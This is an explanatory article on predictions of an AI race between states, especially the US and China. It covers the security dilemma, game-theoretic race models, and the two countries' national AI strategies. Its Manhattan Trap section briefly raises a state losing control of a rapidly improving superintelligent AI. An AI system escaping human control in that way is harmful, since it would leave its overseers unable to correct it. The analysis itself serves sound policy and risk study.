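# The predicted AI race between states and the rise of the US–China race framing

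## What was predicted about an AI race between states

Governments began to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national strategy in the second half of the 2010s. In 2017 China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation that led in AI would rule the world. According to *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives by April 2019. Commentators began calling the contest a race or an arms race, usually between the United States and China.

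A number of researchers, several of them at Oxford and Cambridge, feared that AI could draw states into a competition none of them wanted, and that competing states would be less careful with a risky technology. Most predicted only that a race could emerge if leaders came to believe certain things about AI. Scholars still disagree about whether the United States and China have since entered such a race and, if so, why.

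### The security dilemma

The warnings are based on an older idea from international relations called the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm although neither wants conflict. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950, and in 1978 Robert Jervis explained when it is severe and when it is mild.

Car buying is an everyday example. A parent buys a heavy sport utility vehicle because it protects the children in a crash. Its weight makes a collision more dangerous for people in small cars, so the neighbour buys a heavy vehicle too. After some years, every family on the street has paid more for a heavy car, and none has an advantage over the others. No one wished the others harm. One family cannot solve the problem by going back to a small car, because it would then be the one at risk.

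A government could end that contest by capping the weight of cars, but no higher authority can make and enforce laws for states. Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, explains that international relations scholars call this "anarchy", and that it leaves force as every state's last resort. States also have to guess at one another's motives. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. Software that finds security holes in computer networks is hard to classify as either, since defenders need it as much as attackers do.

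### Arms race, technology race and race framing

People often use "AI race" for both arms races and technology races, which should be distinguished. In an arms race, rival states build up military capability in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. A technology race is a competition to develop or adopt a technology first, whether or not it is military, as when two drug companies pursue the same patent.

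Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win. Either the framing or an actual race can occur without the other. An army raising its spending because a rival raised its own is evidence of an arms race, while a speech about beating China shows only that the speaker believes the framing or finds it useful.

### Risk without a culprit

*Thinking About Risks From AI* set out the general theory in February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, wrote it with Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They began with the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm, for example by spreading a realistic fake video to disrupt politics. In an accident, the system does something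 its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at one culprit or careless engineer.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective to complement the usual focus on accidents and misuse. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes incentives, and it would remain even if any single actor behaved differently. For example, if a prudent general replaces a reckless one and the danger stays about the same, the cause lies in the situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may help more than asking what set off the slide.

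Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation ran on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and all at once. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, so the case illustrates the mechanism without proving it.

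AI can also change the strategic conditions that states face. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing them and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were only defensive. The war that followed need not involve AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this was, and others doubt it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such tracking. They reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

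Structural conditions such as competition can also affect how AI is built and used. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive system would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

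Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can relieve that kind of pressure by binding every firm to the same rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that countries lack "an overarching legitimate authority" that could do the same for them. They cited Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who was well aware that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. Work thought the United States would pursue such weapons only if its adversaries did and their forces, "operating at machine speed", put the Americans at a disadvantage. In this security dilemma, an official who would prefer not to build a weapon expects to build it if a rival does.

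The article mentions winner-take-all competition only briefly, in a list of questions to ask about any new technology. One question is whether the technology makes competition *appear* more winner-take-all, meaning that second place is worth little. The appearance matters because leaders who think the runner-up loses everything have reason to accept dangers they would otherwise refuse, even if their belief is wrong.

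Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain how states could end up in an AI race, but they do not predict a particular race or mention China. Later events between Washington and Beijing can therefore illustrate the mechanism they describe, but cannot confirm a forecast. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, but they treat the plans as a sign of attention rather than as moves in a contest. They end with cases in which rivals agreed to limit a danger, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

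*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on the same work, treats "structural" as a perspective rather than a fixed category, so an accident or misuse can also have structural causes. The same holds for a race. Leaders and lobbyists may make real choices within incentives they did not create, so evidence of a deliberate choice does not rule out structural pressure.

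### Warnings that named a race

The explicit warnings about a race between states came mostly from other texts, and the main ones are slightly older. In the "race dynamics" section of *AI Governance*, a research agenda that shares its title with his handbook chapter, Dafoe (2018) argued that if states expect advanced AI to bring strategic military or economic benefits, an international race could plausibly follow. He defined a technology race by its large gains from being ahead of others, which give competitors strong incentives to sacrifice other things they value, such as safety, transparency and accountability, for a better chance of leading. He was particularly worried that safe use of very powerful systems may require great caution before anyone deploys them, while the race pushes every competitor to take too little. He also asked whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin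 shrinks, a question for formal models of what each side gains by racing.

Much of the agenda consists of questions, some about how a race might start. Dafoe asked about a "Sputnik moment". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, public alarm reshaped US technology policy within months, even though the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that the launch was not significant. Dafoe also asked when states might securitise AI research, by which he meant treating it as a matter of national security. In its full sense, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures.

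Dafoe then listed conditions that make international agreement more likely, and judged AI against them. He thought it did poorly on four:

- the parties need to agree on what compliance consists of;
- they need to be able to verify it easily and quickly;
- the danger from being cheated has to be low;
- the incentives to cheat have to be low.

In favour of agreement, he cited the chance that governments would come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to everyone's existence. He also noted that China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship" compared with the parties to other arms races. This judgement depended more on the circumstances of the time than his others about the prospects for agreement. He made it in August 2018, in a document that already refers to the Trump administration's trade war.

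In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. These included incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead. But they also asked how people could describe the rush to build powerful AI in ways that would encourage collaboration. The paper jointly won the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2026 with a study of technology actors as power brokers in the US–China race.

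Race talk can do this kind of damage because governments act on what they believe about their rivals. *Mainframes*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect investment in safety. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of published ethics guidelines, makes a stronger form of the argument, saying that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precaution and dialogue less likely. These arguments are about what could happen, and in 2018 and 2019 nobody had yet measured whether race talk changed a safety decision.

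Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reported in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018) that a Google search for "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and returned more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. The press database LexisNexis was adding an article on the subject almost every week. These figures count uses of the phrase, including by writers who, like these three, rejected it, and don't measure what armies or laboratories were doing. Some in industry were already criticizing the alarm. Dean Garfield, who headed a US technology trade group, told Politico that fears of a Chinese edge were "grounded in hysteria", though the companies he spoke for had an interest in the outcome.

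Several authors linked the security dilemma to the United States and China. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, described how AI might create a new security dilemma and proposed ways to soften it. His editor, Daniel Byman, wrote in his introduction to the article that the United States, China and other powers were keen to exploit AI in war and afraid that others would get the upper hand. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, described the US–China security dilemma as severe, apparently worsening, and aggravated by mistrust and misperception. It warned that competition could intensify arms racing, but also recorded a good deal of cooperation, including partnerships that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had announced in 2018 with two Chinese AI companies, iFlytek and SenseTime.

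### Why most scholars reject "arms race"

Specialists objected to the military label from the start. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear device or a battleship. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) accordingly predicts many AI arms races among many countries, not a single face-off between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than an arms race approach.

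Later scholarship has largely settled on this view. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that feeds into many parts of the economy and prompts further inventions. A hospital that adopts AI to read scans, for example, adds to its country's experience with the technology without threatening anyone. Dafoe's chapter similarly describes the word "arms" as "largely literally off-point", because states compete mostly over supply chains, infrastructure, strategic industries, scientific capability and prestige. Many of the analyses that Hatz reviewed use broader terms such as "technology race" instead, though she notes that scholars accept that such a race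 could include an arms race in AI's military uses.

Competition over AI can be harmful even if it is not an arms race. Dafoe's argument about caution applies wherever being ahead brings large gains, whether the race is in technology or weapons. The more important disagreement is about how large those gains are. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the answer depends on whether one expects AI to become a "super weapon", and on whether one sees the US–China rivalry as a struggle for survival or a contest for advantage. An article on Lawfare finds that commercial AI products have few of the network effects (a product's gain in value as more people use it) that would let a first mover keep its market.

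Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and some writers expect far more capable systems to follow soon after it. Some also argue that whoever builds AGI first could dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that the mere possibility of such dominance risks setting off an intense security dilemma. Readers can therefore accept the same theory but disagree about how dangerous a race would be, depending on whether they expect AI to spread like electricity or expect AGI to be decisive.

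### Four claims to test

The four claims below are an interpretation of the literature as a whole. None of these writers stated them in this form or listed predictions that events could confirm or refute.

1. States treat AI as a security matter and react to each other. Both halves are necessary. National plans that appear side by side for domestic reasons would not support the claim, whereas a budget, a restriction or a weapons programme that answers a rival's would.

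2. States act from fear more than ambition. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the warning, the nations in a race are those that feel they must build AI quickly to secure their positions and survive. A state that wants primacy, the aim of staying ahead of every rival as distinct from being safe from them, would compete even if its rivals reassured it. Motives are hard to observe, and a government that seeks primacy has every reason to call itself afraid. What it does when it is already ahead, or when a rival offers restraint, is better evidence than what it announces.

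3. Competition weakens caution. Support would come from a government or company that dropped a safety measure because of a rival and would otherwise have kept it. The second condition is the difficult one to establish, since people who dislike a rule for other reasons can also point to the race.

4. Agreement is hard to reach. Dafoe's chapter adds a reason to his list of 2018: a state has to reveal enough about its AI to reassure the other side, without revealing so much that it becomes vulnerable. AI is also more widely spread than nuclear technology, and inspectors would find its dangerous uses harder to separate from its beneficial ones. A binding agreement with working verification would count against the claim. The absence of one is weaker evidence in its favour, because governments that never wanted an agreement would leave the same empty record as governments that tried and failed.

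## How states that want only safety can end up racing

In the car-buying example, a heavy vehicle makes sense to each family because of what the neighbours drive. A state deciding whether to hold back on AI also has to guess what its rival will do. A small numerical example shows how much trust it needs before restraint is worthwhile.

### When holding back pays

Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back on a dangerous AI system or race for it, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for a state.

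| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best, with a payoff of 4, if both hold back. If both race, they spend heavily, take risks and end up level. A state that races alone gains an advantage but also bears the project's cost and danger, so its payoff is 3.

Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that neither state did. If its rival reasons the same way, each will take the other's decision to race as proof that it was right to worry.

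Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The second name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters who work together to trap a stag all eat well, but a hunter will leave to catch a rabbit if he doubts the others. Jervis used the story in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states fail to reach shared goals.

If leaders come to believe that a lead in AI is worth more, so that the lone racer gets 3.8, racing is worth 2 + 1.8*p*, and holding back is better only if *p* is above about 91%. Once the lone racer's payoff passes 4, the value of mutual restraint, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so even complete trust cannot prevent the race. If the lone racer gets 5, for example, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any possible value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states end up with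 2 when they could have had 4.

This can happen without any change in the technology. Leaders who wrongly believe that second place is worthless will act as if the payoff were 5, so if a report or speech persuades them that the stakes are winner-take-all, trust between states may no longer be enough to prevent a race.

False beliefs about a rival's progress can also speed up a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many long-range missiles his country had in 1957, while the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when American officials learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States still had more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can explain the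 start of the build-up better than its continuation.

### Offence, defence and what a rival can see

Jervis's first variable is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If it does, falling behind is more dangerous and getting ahead brings larger gains. If defence has the advantage, a state that held back can still protect itself. In the example above, if being left behind is worth 1 instead of 0, the trust needed for restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

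His second variable is whether offensive and defensive steps look different. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and its rival can see that it is holding back. If they look the same, each side has to guess at *p*.

Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Besides the tracking of missiles and submarines, Rendall and colleagues list fears that AI could help states or terrorists invent new biological weapons and that it could make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Such a defence would threaten other states because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. Other analysts expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. AI can also help defend computer networks. The balance between attack and defence probably differs from one use of AI to another.

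States have trouble judging both the purpose and the strength of a rival's AI. The same data centre can train a model to read medical scans or to break into networks. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have to estimate AI capability with tests that are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can look at the same developments and disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might even enter a war expecting to win.

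### A spiral of fear or a bid for primacy

One state funds military AI as a precaution. Its rival sees the new capability, suspects hostile plans and starts its own programme. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it reads the response as aggression and spends more. Jervis called this process a spiral, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that it can also strain political relations.

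Albert Einstein supported developing the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and he later regretted it. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him saying after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

A state that seeks primacy gets a payoff of 5 from racing alone even if its rival is harmless, because it wants the lead for itself. Evidence that the rival has stopped only makes the lead easier to gain.

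But fear can also raise the payoff to 5. A government may think that the first state to build a decisive AI system will dominate every other, and conclude that it can be safe only if it dominates. Its behaviour will then look much like an attempt to dominate for its own sake. Unlike a government that wants dominance for its own sake, though, a frightened one might change course if it learned that the stakes were lower or if inspectors could show that its rival had stopped.

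Governments may also be unsure what they are trying to win. The AI Frontiers commentary *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) distinguishes between military victory, economic victory and a hybrid in which a great power trades access to AI for allegiance. A government that expects a war fought with AI will keep its best systems away from foreigners, while one that wants to dominate the market will sell them as widely as possible. The commentary finds both Washington and Beijing divided between these aims, so a single motive may not explain everything that either government does.

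### How much caution a racer gives up

In practice, developers can race with more or less caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled this choice for several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states, and three quantities describe each of them:

- Capability (*c*) is the team's skill and resources. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
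- Safety (*s*) is the level of precaution that the team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- Enmity (*e*) measures how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 for indifference to 1 for regarding it as no better than a disaster.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own.

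A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to be a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill counts towards winning. Teams are therefore less safe when there are more of them or more enmity between them, and safer when skill counts for more, because they then gain less from cutting corners.

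The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 2, which means the gap between the least and most capable teams can be worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

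Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the danger, since openness usually seems a way to calm a rivalry. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts corners however capable it is. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams, so a leader that is 0.25 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.25 and accepts a 75% chance of disaster.

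There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. When teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak team is less likely to win.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. No team in the model can withdraw, and the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the second assumption, so luck also affects who wins. In their model, two states compete, and a quantity called decisiveness determines how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and over 99% if it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013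 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. They also qualified the warning about information. Knowing each other's capabilities can lead two states to cut fewer corners if they are far apart and more if they are close. Overall, this openness is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, above 6 in the example they plot. Danger also rises if the eventual loser can cause a disaster with its own tests, since each state then has less control over the overall risk and less reason to be careful.

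They compare this with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States hid its findings and increased its spending. This fits the claim about decisiveness, but the outbreak of war could explain the secrecy just as well.

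*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal study of technology races, focuses on the state that is behind. In its model, that state waits to catch up before using a risky technology if it is far behind or only moderately hostile, but cuts corners on safety if it is very hostile and close behind. According to Hatz, the study also found that investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages states to deploy a less mature system sooner.

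### Is there a prize worth racing for?

All these models assume that getting there first brings a large reward. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that arms races arise across AI as a whole. They expect companies to compete at the expense of safety in particular industries, where regulators who know the industry can step in. A car regulator, for example, can require every maker of self-driving cars to meet the same standard.

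This is a good answer to fears about companies within one country, but a weaker one to fears about states, which have no common regulator. A frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) can serve a hospital, a bank and an army at once, so a government worried about its national position may relax the rules for every industry together.

Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy matters more than inventing it first. Electricity made countries richer and stronger as factories reorganised around it, whether or not those countries had invented the generator. If AI is similar, restraint is easier, because a state that races alone gains less than leaders suppose, and a state that holds back can adopt the technology later and lose little.

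Ding's argument assumes that rivals have time to catch up. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that it applies if AI improves gradually, but not if military capability leaps suddenly. Even gradual progress could leave states competing over how quickly they adopt AI. Governments could then try to slow a rival's adoption by withholding what it needs, as US export controls on advanced chips may do. Ding's argument gives a strong reason to doubt that the inventor gets all the benefits, but it doesn't show that states will stop trying to hold each other back.

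States may also race for prestige, rather than for safety or wealth. According to Hatz, Barnhart (2022) uses the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union to show that prestige drives technological competition, and suggests a parallel with the United States and China. President Eisenhower had given the speed of the American satellite programme low priority, but he made it urgent after Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. That satellite did little to protect Americans, but it showed the world that the United States could put one into orbit too.

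Sputnik is a difficult example because a rocket able to launch a satellite could also carry a warhead, so the launch was frightening as well as humiliating. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same episode to illustrate a race between closely matched rivals who can see each other's progress. The space race shows that a public feat can provoke a rapid response, but not how much of that response was due to pride.

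### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing, but argue that these assumptions imply a race would be self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this advantage and care above all about survival.

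If both assumptions are true, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished, since the finished system could destroy its deterrent. The attack might be a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The racing state could avoid this danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- The rival might not understand what is at stake. In that case it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
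- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because the buildings, energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide.
- The rival might expect to win the race itself. The contest must then be close, which leaves no spare time for safety.

A state that got past this danger could still lose control of what it built. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions, so an American project meant to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

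Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but holding back would then always be best, which contradicts their text.) With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even very imperfect inspections could therefore be useful. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be easier to check than AI in general, because it would need very large data centres visible to satellites. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

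The argument's first weakness is its narrow scope. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that the dominant view in American politics is that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China, and that this does not require a race to superintelligence. A government can want better chips, larger markets and more capable weapons without believing that superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage, and the trap does not apply to such a government.

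The danger of war may also be overstated. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that seems harmless, although they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect policymakers who have never seen superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Leaders could even believe in the benefits of superintelligence but not its dangers, in which case they would race.

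Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show more precisely when restraint fails. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then give three outcomes:

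- If the cost is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- If it is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. This supports Ding's point that restraint is easier when states lose less by coming second. When one state is ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader prefers to pause while its rival races to overtake it.

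The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe is therefore only one of several possibilities. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless present their results as a reason for hope, because they think concern about uncontrolled AI is rising and a pause may become a matter of self-interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their 15% estimate comes from surveys in which experts differ widely.

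### What each motive would look like

If fear drives the competition, a state would step up its measures when its rival seems to be catching up or preparing to attack, and ease them when the rival turns out to be weaker than expected. It would care most about its own weak points, such as networks and nuclear forces that an enemy could disable, and would be willing to accept limits on itself if inspectors could check that the other side was keeping to them. Failure to reach an agreement would not rule out fear as the motive, since a frightened state might reasonably doubt that the inspections work.

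A state that wants primacy can be expected to keep pushing when it is already well ahead, as the United States did with its missiles after 1961, and to treat a rival's general progress as a problem even if that progress threatens nobody in particular. It may also propose agreements, but ones that preserve its lead. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an agreement of this kind. A rival's suspicion does not prove the motive, so the terms of an offer are better evidence than the other side's reaction to it.

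If prestige matters most, public achievements should provoke the strongest reactions, even when they have little military use. Governments should then spend more on projects the world will notice than on secret ones, and lose some interest once they have visibly caught up. Prestige cannot easily explain why South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990.

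## National AI strategies and whether they answer one another

Governments publish their AI plans, so readers can compare the dates and wording to see whether one plan was written in response to another. A plan written in response to a rival's should come later and include something its drafters would have left out if the rival had done nothing.

### AlphaGo and China's first AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) reports that two professors who advised on China's later AI plan called this a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy at once. The next month, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. When AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked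 first in the world, the government blocked live coverage.

The evidence for this account is thin. As Quartz noted, it came from two professors whom the New York Times did not name, and they said only that the Go defeats had played a role. China's first major AI plan was also part of an economic campaign that began in 2015, the year before Lee's match. The state planning commission, two ministries and the internet regulator issued the plan in May 2016, two months after his defeat. CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that they wrote it to carry out the campaign, which aimed to spread the internet through the economy. They wanted to "cultivate new momentum for economic development" and set a target for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. AlphaGo probably still made AI more urgent for Chinese leaders.

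Ding's clearest example of China reacting to Washington is its response to the "Third Offset" strategy. The US Department of Defense announced the strategy in 2014, aiming to keep American forces ahead of their rivals through new technology. Chinese defence analysts followed it closely, and according to Ding, China's armed forces revised their modernisation plans to invest more in AI.

### The American reports of 2016

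The Obama administration published two documents on AI in October 2016 and another in December. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, surveyed the field and made recommendations for federal agencies. Its stated aim was "preparing the United States for a future in which AI plays a growing role". The council's companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, set priorities for federally funded research. The December document, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, covered AI's effects on the economy and jobs.

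These documents made recommendations but provided no new money. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) put American spending on unclassified AI research at about $1 billion a year. The research plan compared China with the United States, and Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research* drew attention to its figures showing that China published more journal articles on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. The administration was therefore aware of competition, but it presented AI mainly as a domestic change that Americans should prepare for.

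### China's plan of 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's three stages, with minimum targets for the yearly output of the AI industry and of related industries.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced levels | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
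| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

One trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. Ding cites a market estimate that China's core AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the 2020 target implied tenfold growth in three years. China was well behind the United States when the State Council set these goals, scoring 17 to its 33 on Ding's rough index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities.

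The State Council gave no total budget for reaching the targets. It told officials to use existing funds and attract private investment. The government had already added AI to a list of national science "megaprojects" in February 2017, which brought substantial funding, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund for the industry that June.

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage", and linked AI to national security. It also told researchers, companies and military units to share what they developed. But the passage on competition refers to "the world's major developed countries" and does not single out the United States.

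Experts who translated the plan disagreed about its main purpose. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers argued that it was aimed mostly at China's own problems, such as the rising cost of health care in an ageing country and poor transport in large cities. He thought it would be a mistake to see it as a "ploy for world domination", and compared it to a wish list for Santa, with little on how to fulfil the wishes. In the same brief, Elsa Kania gave more weight to rivalry. She thought China's leaders saw AI innovation as a core part of international competition and that China might surpass the United States.

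The text supports both readings because many offices had to agree to it. Creemers thought some sections and phrases were there only to soothe officials elsewhere in the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, who wrote another part of the brief, thought the Ministry of Science and Technology was using AI to regain its waning influence. The May 2016 plan had made four agencies responsible for the AI industry, but the 2017 plan put a new AI office under that ministry alone. In December 2017 the industry ministry, one of the four agencies, issued its own action plan. The rapid succession of Chinese AI plans was therefore partly a result of competition among ministries.

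Axios reported the State Council's plan under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S.," although the plan set industrial targets and expressed a wish to lead. The headline is an early example of race framing that went beyond the document it described.

### How closely Beijing watched Washington

Chinese planners studied American policy. Scholars from the internet company Tencent and a government research institute wrote a book on AI strategy that surveyed other countries' plans. They called the United States "Defend the lead" America and said it had more AI strategies and policy reports than any other country. Searches for AI on Baidu, China's main search engine, jumped when the White House released its first report in October 2016. Ding also cites analysts who found similarities between the State Council's plan and the three American reports. In the China Brief article *Technological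 Entanglement?*, Kania writes that AI became a top priority in Beijing partly because of AlphaGo and partly because of concern about the American agenda of late 2016.

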